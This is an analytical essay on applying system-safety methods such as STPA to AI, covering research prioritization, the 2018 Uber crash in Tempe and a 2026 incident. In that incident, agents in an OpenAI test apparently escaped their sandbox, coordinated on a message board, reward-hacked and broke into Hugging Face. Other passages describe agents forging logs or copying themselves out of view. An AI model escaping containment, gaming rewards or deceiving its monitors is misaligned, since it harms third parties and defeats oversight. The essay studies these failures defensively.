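In one scenario, the evaluators report that the model cannot break into a company's computer network, and the committee releases it. The released model can do so because the product team gave it a tool for running code after the tests began, and nobody was responsible for telling the evaluators. The evaluators ran their tests correctly, the tool works and the committee followed its rules, but the committee's process model was wrong. The analysts therefore require the product team to report every change of tools to the evaluators, and the committee to treat test results as expired once the product changes.

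In another scenario, the feedback is accurate. The committee knows that two tests are unfinished, but a competitor has announced a launch and the largest customer is threatening to leave. The company's rules let the committee waive a test by majority vote, and its members' bonuses depend on the launch date. They waive both tests and release the model. The fault is in how the committee decides, which Leveson and Thomas call the control algorithm, and in the pressure on it from above. The analysts would require any waiver to have the consent of someone whose pay does not depend on the launch. They would also require the government to ensure that it hears about any waived test before the release.

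A safe command can also fail because it isn't fully carried out. Suppose the committee orders a withdrawal and the engineers remove the model from the company's own service, but a business partner keeps running a copy. To prevent this, the company has to keep a list of every place the model runs and rehearse a withdrawal. If anyone can download the model, the committee has to decide on the release knowing that it can't be reversed.

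An experienced manager might have thought of all this without STPA, but one advantage of the method is that it links each requirement to the scenario and hazard it came from. If, two years later, someone proposes dropping the rule about waivers, the company can look up why it exists.

### STPA on AI systems

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three real projects: a Dutch model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature infants, a Canadian system that learns to set insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use to plan videos. Their sources ranged from one meeting and a published article for the sepsis model to eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people for the image generators. They drew three control structures for each project, covering different stages of its development and use.

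The drawing raised the question of whether doctors may ignore the sepsis model's warning, which would not come up in a test of the model's accuracy. If they may ignore it, the warning is feedback and the doctors are in control. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the warning is a control action and the model constrains the doctors. The model would therefore need different safeguards in the two hospitals, even if its error rate were the same.

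Missing feedback between teams was a common loss scenario in all three projects. Developers often train a model on data that another group collected and processed, and have no regular way to tell that group about problems. For the image generators, the person responsible for safety requirements might not have time to review the data before the launch. Rismani and colleagues conclude that the steps of STPA carry over to AI with a few adaptations, and they wrote a guideline for analysts with no training in system safety. They showed that analysts can apply STPA to AI, but they tried no other method on the same projects, so they did not show that STPA finds more than another method would.

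*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied STPA to the most advanced models. According to Mylius, the companies that develop these models look for hazards through workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, and their safety policies describe no systematic method. Mylius analyzed a published scenario in which a company uses an AI agent for its own research without knowing whether it can trust the agent. The loss to be prevented was the agent's theft of the company's code.

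One unsafe control action in this analysis is a delayed shutdown. Security staff detect an attempt to send code out of the company, but an important research project is under way and competition is fierce. They believe closer monitoring will be enough, and they lack the authority to overrule the research managers. In another scenario, a command to reset the agent's memory fails because of a bug. Nobody notices because the system never checks whether the reset worked, which was also the flaw in the valve light at Three Mile Island.

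Mylius tested whether STPA would reveal causes missing from an existing safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. It did, but this was an easy test because the safety case was a sketch that its writers had not meant to be exhaustive. Mylius also grants that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. He recommends a trial on a real system, in which one or two people would apply STPA to a single threat and compare their findings with those of the company's current methods.

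Researchers have also used this approach to study how people might lose control of AI altogether. In 2024, the UK government's AI Safety Institute used one of Leveson's generic control structures as the starting point for some of its risk modeling. An analyst can search such a structure for weak points by checking whether each controller can sense, understand, decide and act. A company that runs an agent senses its behavior mainly through logs, so a false log would keep the company from seeing what the agent did. A regulator might receive accurate reports but have too few staff to understand them.

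Unlike aircraft brakes, AI agents could interfere with their controllers. A capable agent with bad aims could falsify the log, persuade the person who reads it, or copy itself to a computer the company does not monitor. Loss of control might then happen through a series of breaches, each making the next easier, rather than all at once. STPA can account for this, because Leveson and Thomas already tell analysts concerned with security to consider an adversary who forges feedback or blocks commands. So far, this work mostly organizes familiar concerns, which helps people see where a safeguard is missing but does not show how likely any breach is.

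### Comparisons with older methods

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Others have had more mixed results.

The usual rival, besides fault trees, is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Analysts who use FMEA go through the components one at a time and work out how each could fail and what would follow. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied both methods to a car system that warns the driver of a coming crash and brakes if the driver does not react. STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA 21. When the researchers matched the two lists, 11 of the STPA hazards corresponded to 13 of the FMEA hazards, because in two cases a single STPA hazard covered two from FMEA. That left 11 hazards that only STPA had found and 8 that only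 FMEA had found. (A diagram in the same article gives 9 for STPA, which does not fit its own list.)

Only FMEA found that the switch from automatic to manual braking could fail, and the analyst gave this failure the joint highest risk score. STPA can therefore miss hazards that older methods find. It did give more detailed causes, especially lost or delayed signals between components, and none of the hazards that only FMEA found was a bad interaction between components. The two analyses took about the same time, by the researchers' rough estimate. But a different person did each analysis, which may explain some of the differences.

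*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2016) reduced this problem by using more analysts. Its 21 participants, students at the University of Stuttgart, applied STPA, FMEA and fault trees to the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. They identified a wider range of safety requirements with STPA but needed more time. They found the three methods about equally easy to use. Experienced analysts might work faster. The number of requirements also doesn't show how many would have prevented an accident.

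Sulaman and colleagues point out that the most favorable comparisons come from people who developed STPA or worked with its developers. In one, analysts studied a new procedure for letting aircraft change altitude over the ocean and identified 19 safety requirements missing from both official analyses. In another, analysts used STPA to find causes of accidents to a Japanese cargo spacecraft that fault trees had missed, including flaws in software and system design. The analysts' ties to STPA are a reason for caution, but anyone with the official documents can check whether they include the 19 requirements.

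Google has tried the method on the reliability of its own services. Mylius reports that two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects, and that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging because the work took little time and the incidents were real. But Thomas co-wrote the account of the trial, and a defect's importance is easier to recognize after an incident than before.

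Together, the comparisons support using STPA where software and people interact closely, and adding FMEA where a component failure could be serious. The claim that STPA costs much less has weaker support, at least for beginners. None of the comparisons involved a large AI model.

### What the analysis leaves open

STPA does not estimate probabilities. Leveson and Thomas describe it as a worst-case method and tell analysts to list an unsafe control action even if an existing safeguard would probably prevent the harm. Leaving out probabilities avoids the false precision of multiplying guesses, but it also makes repairs harder to prioritize. A release committee with forty loss scenarios and enough money for ten repairs can start with the most serious losses, but it can't use STPA to estimate how much each repair would reduce the risk.

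FMEA does include a ranking, for which the analyst multiplies scores from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. The results can be misleading too. In the car study, an attack with forged signals got the highest severity score but only 15 out of a possible 125 overall, because the analyst thought it very unlikely. Mylius argues that expert judgment may be the best option when data are scarce and the possible harm is severe. That may be true, but someone still has to decide which repairs to pay for.

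The results also depend on the analysts' values and assumptions, as Rismani and colleagues acknowledge. If the two analysts at the invented company had worried most about biased answers, they would have started from a different hazard and ended with different requirements. Researchers who tested whether people repeating an analysis reach the same results found only weak to moderate reliability for STPA and two other systems-based methods. The loss scenarios seem to be the hardest part. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal way to write them, partly because new users can get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. Rismani and colleagues also warn that people could use a poor analysis to justify an unsafe design.

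A careful analysis takes time and expertise, and an AI company changes its products often. Mylius replies that much of the work can be reused, since a new model may fit into nearly the same control structure as the old one. He suggests that language models could do part of the analysis. This would save time and expert labor, but if the company used the model under analysis, or a close relative of it, the analysis could miss the same problems that the system misses.

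The hardest problem is that developers do not write an AI model's behavior. Rismani and colleagues point out that developers choose a model's training data and design but do not control what it learns, and sometimes do not understand it. Engineers can read a brake controller's code to find out when it will treat the aircraft as landed, and they can ask pilots what they believe. They have no equally reliable way to find out what an AI agent takes to be true, so they largely have to guess at its process model.

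The control structure is still useful because it does not depend on the agent's obedience. Analysts can treat the agent as a component that might do anything within its power, and put the constraints around it. To do this, they need a list of what it can do. A brake controller has a handful of commands, so two people can consider all four types of unsafe control action for each command in an afternoon. An agent with a web browser and permission to run code has an unlimited number of possible actions, so analysts cannot check them all, even with a complete set of error types. A company can reduce the number of possible actions by giving the agent only the tools and permissions its task requires. If the analysts still cannot say what the agent is able to do, the committee should know that before the release.

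## Choosing safety work when causes are indirect

A company can use STPA to find weak points in a release decision, but not to decide whether to spend its next million dollars on more safety reviewers or on research into detecting dishonest models. Funders and researchers face similar choices for the whole field, and many of them ask how a project would directly reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside criticize this question in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 essay series that makes the sociotechnical systems view one of three pillars of safety research. The other two are following the precedents of machine-learning research and not making models more capable in the name of safety.

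### The argument for diffuse factors

Researchers who have to show a direct effect tend to choose projects with few steps between the work and the accident it prevents. Hendrycks and Woodside compare this to thinking that computer security is all about firewalls. Choosing projects this way leaves out diffuse factors, such as incentives or staffing, which change the odds of many accidents without directly causing any one of them.

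Improving a diffuse factor can reduce risk more than a direct fix. Suppose a company faces 20 kinds of accident, all equally likely and equally bad. A filter that prevents one kind removes 5 percent of the risk. A bigger safety team that makes every kind 10 percent less likely removes 10 percent, although nobody could identify a specific accident it had prevented.

Nobody knows the real figure for the safety team. Statistics can supply such a figure for some diffuse factors. Doctors know that smoking causes cancer even though they can't be sure it caused a particular patient's cancer. But nobody can run a trial on AI catastrophes, so Hendrycks and Woodside recommend working on factors that have proved useful in other hazardous industries. They compile a list from Perrow, La Porte, Leveson and others. The table groups their factors and gives an invented example for most of them.

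| Group | Factors on the list | Example at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Pressures | Productivity, competition, social pressure, incentives, rules and regulations | Bonuses depend on the launch date |
| Resources | Size of the safety team, its budget and computing power, the cost of safety mechanisms | The safety team waits weeks for the computers it needs to test a model |
| Upkeep | Alarm fatigue, less inspection and maintenance | Reviewers ignore alerts because most are false |
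| Design | Lack of layered defenses, redundancy or fail-safes | Nobody can pause an agent without crashing the service it runs |
| Culture | Safety culture | Researchers roll their eyes when someone mentions safety (a complaint from the essays) |

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* adds the judgment of an organization's leaders. It also argues for starting early, citing an estimate for the US Department of Defense that about 75 percent of safety-critical decisions occur early in a system's development. Research that makes a safety feature cheaper today could lead a future developer to include it.

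The evidence behind the list is weaker than the comparison with smoking suggests. Medical researchers compared smokers with nonsmokers, while much of the literature on accidents covers only organizations that had a disaster. The writers Hendrycks and Woodside draw on also disagree with each other. The list includes a lack of redundancy as a danger, but Perrow collected cases where added safeguards helped cause the accident. So a factor's presence on the list is a reason to examine it, but is not enough to show that changing it would make an AI company safer.

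Hendrycks and Woodside write that people still need to understand the causal links between research and its impact, even when those links are indirect. It is therefore fair to ask researchers how their work would reduce risk, provided they are allowed to give a long answer with several branches.

### Should the field spread its bets?

In the same essays, Hendrycks and Woodside argue that the field should pursue many research directions at once, because nobody knows what the first very dangerous system will look like. Individuals can specialize, but if they all choose the problem they consider most important and their judgments are similar, they will end up in the same few areas. Hendrycks and Woodside think this had already happened. Safety researchers spent much of their effort on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, while the rest of the field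 was making faster progress with other kinds of deep learning. Reinforcement learning from human ratings later became a standard part of training language models, which makes the earlier focus look less misguided but also supports the view that nobody could tell in advance which direction would matter.

They also argue that safety factors multiply, so that working on only one amounts to setting the others to zero. This is an exaggeration, because a neglected factor normally keeps its current value. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that researchers find a good safety technique and a 20 percent chance that companies would then use it. The chance of both is 10 percent. Raising the first figure by 10 points gives 0.6 × 0.2, or 12 percent, while raising the second by 10 points gives 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 percent. If the two improvements take the same effort, the field should work on the second.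 When factors multiply, it therefore makes sense to look for the weakest one rather than spread effort evenly.

The essays' main analogy is with finance, where investors avoid putting all their money into the option with the highest expected return. An interpretability researcher objected in a comment that the analogy fails. Investors diversify because they will accept a lower average return in exchange for less variable results. Safety researchers want to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible, so they have no reason to give up any expected reduction in risk for a steadier result. The researcher also pointed out that some people are much better at one kind of research than another, and that a line of research might be useless until it is mature, in which case splitting the effort could waste all of it.

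The objection is correct about the analogy. A particular catastrophe either happens or does not, so safety work can only reduce its probability. But spreading effort across research directions can reduce that probability too. Suppose the field has ten teams and two research directions, and success in either would prevent the catastrophe. If all ten teams work on the first direction, it has a 40 percent chance of success. The table compares this with giving each direction five teams, under three invented assumptions.

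| Assumption | Chance of success with five teams on each | With all ten on the first |
|---|---|---|
| Five teams have a 30% chance in the first direction and 25% in the second, independently | 47.5% | 40% |
| The same chances, but the second succeeds only if the first does | 30% | 40% |
| Five teams have only a 5% chance in either direction, independently | About 10% | 40% |

In the first row, splitting the teams is better because returns diminish. The first five teams add 30 points to the first direction and the next five add only 10, so the second five do more good elsewhere. In the second row, the two directions fail for the same reasons, so the second adds nothing. In the third row, the work has to mature before it helps. So the case for spreading effort depends on facts about the research, which people can investigate, and does not require a dislike of variance.

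Another reason is the value of information, which the objector accepted as probably sufficient on balance. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, an article on managing research, describes continuing two or more approaches until a clear choice is possible. This keeps managers' options open while they gather information for the decision. The same reasoning implies that they should stop funding an approach once they have learned enough.

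Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, considered when the US Air Force should develop several designs in parallel. The case was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, did not know which design was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system. AI safety also needs a large advance, and researchers do not know which approach is best. They can test some approaches cheaply on small models, but testing others requires training one of the largest models.

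Vaccine funders have supported several approaches at once in a similar situation. In 2017, the epidemic-preparedness coalition CEPI invited proposals for technologies that could quickly produce a vaccine against a disease nobody had yet identified, initially offering about $140 million. According to *Prioritizing investments in rapid response vaccine technologies for emerging infections*, six projects from this call went on to develop COVID-19 vaccines. *Option-based guarantees to accelerate urgent, high-risk vaccines* adds that the first success may not be good enough, since the US regulator had said it would approve a vaccine that was only 50 percent effective. Clinical trials show vaccine developers which candidates work, but safety researchers often have no comparable test for the danger that worries them most.

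### Counting assumptions instead of projects

Spreading effort across projects also protects the field against a mistaken assumption, but only if some of the projects do not rely on it. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail, such as a sudden jump in capabilities or a model that learns early in training to fake good behavior.

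Three of the cheapest techniques had nearly the same weaknesses. In the first, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model on the ratings. In the second, an AI gives the ratings. In the third, developers use a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. The second and third were vulnerable to the same six conditions, and the first to five of those six. A funder who supported all three could believe they had diversified, even though the techniques relied mostly on the same assumptions.

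Debate and representation engineering complemented each other much better. In debate, two AIs argue in front of a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and adjust a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. The only condition that clearly threatened both was dangerous generalization from training, but that threatened six of the seven techniques overall.

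Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. The entries in their comparison are judgments drawn from the literature, not measured failure rates, and other researchers might reasonably fill it in differently. Funders can still use it to count techniques that fail for different reasons, which is more informative than counting projects. One of these techniques can be more useful than a more reliable one that fails along with the others.

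Different pieces of evidence can share assumptions too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a hypothetical in which an AI agent produces ten papers, each with evidence that the agent's successor is not scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. If the papers use the same methods and the same reviewers missed the same mistakes, they are much weaker evidence than ten independent studies would be.

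### Stories that fit any project

Almost any project can be connected to a diffuse factor. A company could claim, perhaps correctly, that a faster chatbot improves safety by earning money for the safety team, or that a staff party does so by improving communication between teams. Some of the societal factors that Hendrycks and Woodside list, such as better public reasoning and wider moral concern, are broad enough to cover most of education and politics.

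*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* includes a questionnaire that could have prevented this. It asks researchers to name the direct and diffuse effects of their work and describe how it might do harm, and it suggests they say what would change their minds. But the answers can be very vague. A completed example for a paper on anomaly detection lists eight diffuse factors, including audits, incident reports and less human error. The form doesn't ask for evidence that any of them has improved or for a date by which it should.

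The accompanying advice on experiments is stricter and calls for measuring both the safety property researchers want and the model's general abilities. In image recognition, for example, more accurate models also tend to detect anomalies better, so an improved detection score may show only that the model is better overall.

Hendrycks and Woodside recognize that indirect work can also drift from its purpose, especially when the people doing it care less about that purpose. They want researchers and funders who do care about catastrophic risk to keep checking that the work stays relevant. That would help, but caring about the goal is a weak safeguard against drift, so a project also needs a check that still works when its supporters have become attached to it. The people who approved the Challenger launch cared about the astronauts' lives, and their standards slipped anyway.

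### A checkable indirect claim

A claim that a project will reduce a hazard indirectly can be checked if its supporters commit to specifics before the work starts. They should name the hazard and the people they expect to act differently, and list the intermediate effects in order, with dates. They should also say how they will find out what would have happened without the project, and which results would make them stop.

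Finally, they should look for reactions that could offset the benefit. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of competing AI companies. In the model, more effective safety work reduces risk, but the companies respond by racing faster, which cancels 26 to 34 percent of the reduction. The percentages depend on the model's assumptions, but anyone who promises to make safety work more effective should consider whether companies will race faster as a result.

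Suppose an AI company wants to introduce a scheme for reporting incidents and near misses. Its supporters claim the company will learn about agents exceeding their permissions early enough to prevent serious harm. They could write down the following expectations, with deadlines that suit the company.

| By when | Expected effect | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Staff on many teams send reports, including some about their own mistakes | Nearly all reports come from the safety team |
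| 6 months | Someone investigates each report within two weeks | The backlog grows every month |
| 9 months | Reports lead to changes in permissions, tools or procedures | Most cases end with a reminder to be careful |
| 18 months | Agents exceed their permissions less often for the same amount of work | The rate stays the same or rises |

The number of reports would be a poor measure of success, because it can rise when staff become more honest or when agents behave worse. Auditors could instead search a random sample of the agents' logs and check what share of the incidents they find had been reported. If staff had reported 10 of the 40 incidents found before the scheme and 24 of the 40 found a year later, the reporting rate would have risen from 25 to 60 percent.

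The company could also introduce the scheme in half of its teams, chosen at random, and in the rest six months later. With only a dozen teams, this would give weak evidence about rare incidents, but it could show whether staff report more and whether managers act on the reports. The company should also check whether managers start citing the scheme as a reason to shorten pre-release tests, which could cancel the benefit.

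Even if every expectation came true, the company would not know how much it had reduced the risk of a catastrophe, because catastrophes may not have the same causes as small incidents. Better reporting may well prevent an agent with too many permissions from destroying a customer's data, but it would do little about a model that hides its aims and leaves nothing unusual to report. The supporters should therefore claim a benefit only for the first kind of danger, and the company should fund other work on the second.

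## Two AI accidents examined as system failures

There is enough public evidence about two AI accidents to apply these ideas to them. In 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An investigator could describe either accident as a chain of events or as the failure of a whole system, but the second is worth the extra work only if it leads to repairs that the first does not.

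### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, well away from any crosswalk. A Volvo fitted with experimental driving software by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group approached at about 45 miles an hour. One employee, the operator, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what followed in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), on which the table is based.

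| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and does not expect her to enter the car's lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
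| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, but holds back the brakes for one second | Looks up shortly afterwards |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

Whenever the software changed its classification of an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that Herzberg was walking across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's engineers added the one-second delay deliberately because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash, not if it could only make the crash less severe.

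The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She had spent about a third of the drive looking down toward it, although she knew Uber prohibited phone use.

This chain of events leads to the operator, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, which was probably enough. A company that treated this as the whole explanation would dismiss her and remind the other operators of the rule about phones, a response Uber had already tried. In the eleven months up to February 2018, it had caught 18 operators breaking the rule, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine.

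### The decisions behind the crash

The systems account starts months earlier, with the safeguards that Uber removed or weakened. Uber switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever the experimental software controlled the car, because the Volvo system's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each test car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. Uber then made note-taking easier with a tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos.

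Each of these decisions had a reason, and each made safety depend more on the operator's attention. The delayed braking and the empty passenger seat would have mattered little if she had been alert, but when her attention failed, nothing else was in place to stop the car. Her attention played the same role as the shared patient record in the invented hospital, where errors in the record disabled three safeguards at once.

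Her inattention was also fairly predictable. The NTSB cites research from several industries showing that people are very poor at monitoring automated systems, and that they get worse as the systems fail less often. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times. Improving the software can therefore make the operator less likely to catch its mistakes, and testing the software alone would not reveal this feedback effect.

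The board traced Uber's weak oversight to an "inadequate safety culture". The group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager and had no experience in safety management. Uber applied its drug-testing policy only sporadically and never tested this operator, even after the crash. The board ruled out impairment, so the lack of testing did not contribute to the death, but it is evidence of the company's poor safety culture. The lack of a dedicated safety manager matters more, because the person who was supposed to assess the risks of testing also had to run operations.

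Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, analyzed 48 reports and documents about the crash and sorted the sources of risk into five domains. The table gives one fact from the paper for each. (The matching follows the plain meaning of the labels, and Macrae might place some of the facts elsewhere.)

| Domain | Example |
|---|---|
| Structural | Uber chose Arizona partly for its light regulation, after California had revoked the company's licenses |
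| Organizational | Operators and other staff could not halt testing when they saw a safety problem |
| Technological | The software gave the operator no warning when its one-second delay began |
| Epistemic | Uber could put new software on public roads before it had passed a defined set of track tests |
| Cultural | Some operators reportedly felt pressure to drive as many miles as possible |

Of these facts, only the missing warning appears in a second-by-second account. The five domains are a useful checklist for an investigator who might otherwise stop at the software and the operator. But Macrae derived them from this crash and from existing theories of accidents, so we should expect them to fit it. They also do not rank the causes.

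### Half a second

According to Macrae, police investigators calculated that Herzberg would have been clear of the car if she had walked just 2.1 feet further. That takes about half a second at an ordinary walking pace, so almost anything that slowed the car a little earlier would have saved her.

The single change with the best evidence behind it is leaving Volvo's emergency braking on. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, and the car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own system and assumed perfect sensors, but the British organization Thatcham Research also tested the same model of car on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

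Uber could have made this change. After the crash, its engineers changed their radars' frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system would have priority in controlling the brakes. Nine months after Herzberg's death, Uber's cars were back on public roads with both systems running.

A better safety culture could have stopped the car only through some other change, such as working brakes or a second person in the car. Safety culture better explains why Uber had not solved the braking conflict before it started testing on public roads than why the car did not stop. Robert Sumwalt, the board's chairman, had this in mind when he called the actions of the software and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", as IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) reports.

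Visual Expert, a website about human perception and accidents, criticizes the board for describing Uber's failings at length but naming only the operator in its statement of probable cause. The criticism is fair, because the board lists Uber's failings as contributing factors and the evidence does not support ranking them below the operator's. Correcting either would probably have prevented the death.

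### How the agents reached Hugging Face

The second accident began in a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI agents can attack software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated environment. Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, since OpenAI reports that 198 of them have never been solved by any model.

The agents got out through a shared internal software service, then entered Hugging Face by exploiting flaws in the company's systems and using login credentials that people had left exposed online. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

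Described as a chain of events, the accident began when an agent with an impossible task looked for a way to cheat and found other agents doing the same. Together they broke into Hugging Face, mainly to find clues about how OpenAI scored the test. They had already worked out how to generate the correct answers, but they believed that a grader would read the records of their work and disqualify any answer obtained by cheating. No such grader existed, and they could have earned perfect scores by submitting the answers they had. Hundreds of agents attacked another company because of this mistaken belief about the test, which in Leveson's terms was an error in their process model.

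Someone who reads only this chain would sensibly remove the impossible tasks and repair the flaws, but would overlook the people who were supposed to be watching.

### What OpenAI's staff noticed

OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, 2026, includes the company's account of who noticed what. The restart date also appears in the outside investigation.

| Date | What people noticed | What they decided |
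|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and some unauthorized internet access | OpenAI mentions no decision |
| June 27 | After an alert, responders found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the shared service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| July 5 | After the service failed, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator-level control of it | They took it offline, closed the flaw and rebuilt the service |
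| July 7 | The repaired service was running | OpenAI approved a restart of the evaluations |
| July 17 | OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had reported a break-in | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 and 20 | An alert revealed unusual activity in OpenAI's systems, and responders connected it to the break-in | They stopped the evaluations and told Hugging Face |

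Hugging Face had already locked the agents out on July 13, six days before the alert.

The responders on June 27 knew about the message board. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents knew that the service had been taken over but, according to OpenAI, did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. The company had the information, but it had not reached the people who needed it, which is what Barkett and colleagues mean by structural secrecy.

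Without that information, the takeover looked like an ordinary security problem, and the staff handled it as one. They closed the flaw, tightened access to the service and told its manufacturer. But these steps didn't address the agents' tendency to look for a way out. Within about a day of the restart, agents reached the internet again, and they then exploited a different flaw that nobody had known about.

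The slow response may also have made the agents more likely to attempt break-ins. An internal research model carried out most of the attack, and OpenAI had been training it while the message board and the route to the internet were open. In a later review, OpenAI found that agents had sometimes earned rewards by breaking into parts of their environment that they were not supposed to use, and that such attempts became more common during one of the training runs. The model might have learned less of this behavior if someone had closed the route in May, but nobody can tell how much less without a comparable run in which the route was closed.

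The sequence resembles the normalization of deviance at NASA, because staff saw a departure from the rules more than once and let the work continue. But it lasted about six weeks, while the O-ring damage at NASA recurred over five years. Different people may also have made each decision without knowing about the others.

### Training, security or organization?

Commentators have explained the incident in three ways. The first is that the fault lies in how OpenAI trained its models. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026) explains that a model trained to complete tasks can learn to treat every obstacle, including a safeguard, as something to get around. OpenAI's examples support this. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it, but it found a way to reach the hidden original, copied it and received a reward. Wijk and colleagues add that the agents recognized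 in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds and unethical, but joined it anyway.

Training was not the whole cause, however, because the tendency it produced depended heavily on the test conditions. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that giving models the instructions and software environment its paying customers use could reduce attempts to break into forbidden systems to less than 1 percent of their previous rate.

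Others blame weak security. Newstex's *From simulation to reality* quotes Andrew Chipman of the security company ProCircular, who thinks OpenAI should have physically separated the test from the internet and doubts that it took even basic precautions. His doubt is too harsh, because OpenAI did isolate the agents from one another and block their direct access to the internet. But many of the isolated environments connected to the same service, so a flaw in that service gave the agents a way around the other barriers. Complete physical separation would almost certainly have protected Hugging Face, whatever the agents had learned in training.

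The last explanation is organizational. *The Hugging Face hack could indicate cultural issues at OpenAI* (2026) raised it on August 31 in MIT Technology Review's newsletter The Algorithm. According to the newsletter Interconnects, AI companies watch their models too little because of frenetic competition and the culture of San Francisco. The decisions on June 27 and July 7 fit this explanation, and OpenAI has since promised to clarify who may pause or restart work after such an incident, which suggests that this was unclear before. But people under no time pressure could have made the same decisions on the same dates if they had misjudged the danger. There is no public evidence on whether a deadline influenced either decision.

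All three explanations can be true, because each identifies a condition without which the attack would probably not have happened. They differ more in how many other accidents their fixes would prevent. Physical separation is the most effective single change for this accident, but it would not help with an agent that needs the internet to serve a customer. Better training would help in both settings, but no one yet knows how to achieve it reliably. Stopping the run on June 27 would have prevented the July attack only if OpenAI had then kept such tests closed until it understood the agents' behavior.

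OpenAI is relying heavily on monitoring. It has expanded a system that reads agents' written reasoning, and says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Before the incident, this monitoring had focused on internal coding, with less attention to research and testing. Uber had made a similar mistake by not reviewing camera footage that showed what it needed to know. But better monitoring would not necessarily have changed the outcome, because the June alert did reach OpenAI's staff and they let the run continue. The company's new rule for responding to serious alerts may therefore matter more than the monitor. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

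### Rules that exempted supervised tests

Regulators in both cases had a similar blind spot. Seventeen days before Herzberg's death, Arizona's governor ordered companies that test cars with nobody inside to confirm in writing that they met certain requirements. Uber had an operator in the car, so it did not have to submit anything. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* reports that investigators asked whether state bodies had sought safety information from companies testing such cars and learned that the state had collected none.

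*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes a US bill, drafted in July 2026, that would require large AI developers to report certain serious incidents, but only if they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The break-in at Hugging Face began in a structured test, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report it.

Supervision was among the things that failed in both accidents, and the people harmed had not agreed to take part in a test. These facts weaken the seemingly reasonable argument for regulating tests more lightly when someone is there to step in. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, also sees a large blind spot in AI policy in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*.

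### Two kinds of investigation

The NTSB is an independent federal agency that Congress requires to investigate transportation accidents. It has legal powers to obtain evidence, and it decides for itself which questions to pursue. In Tempe it investigated for 20 months, examining the software, the operator, Uber's management, the road, and the state and federal regulators. It made recommendations to Uber, Arizona and the federal road-safety agency. The NTSB does not assign legal liability, and the law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

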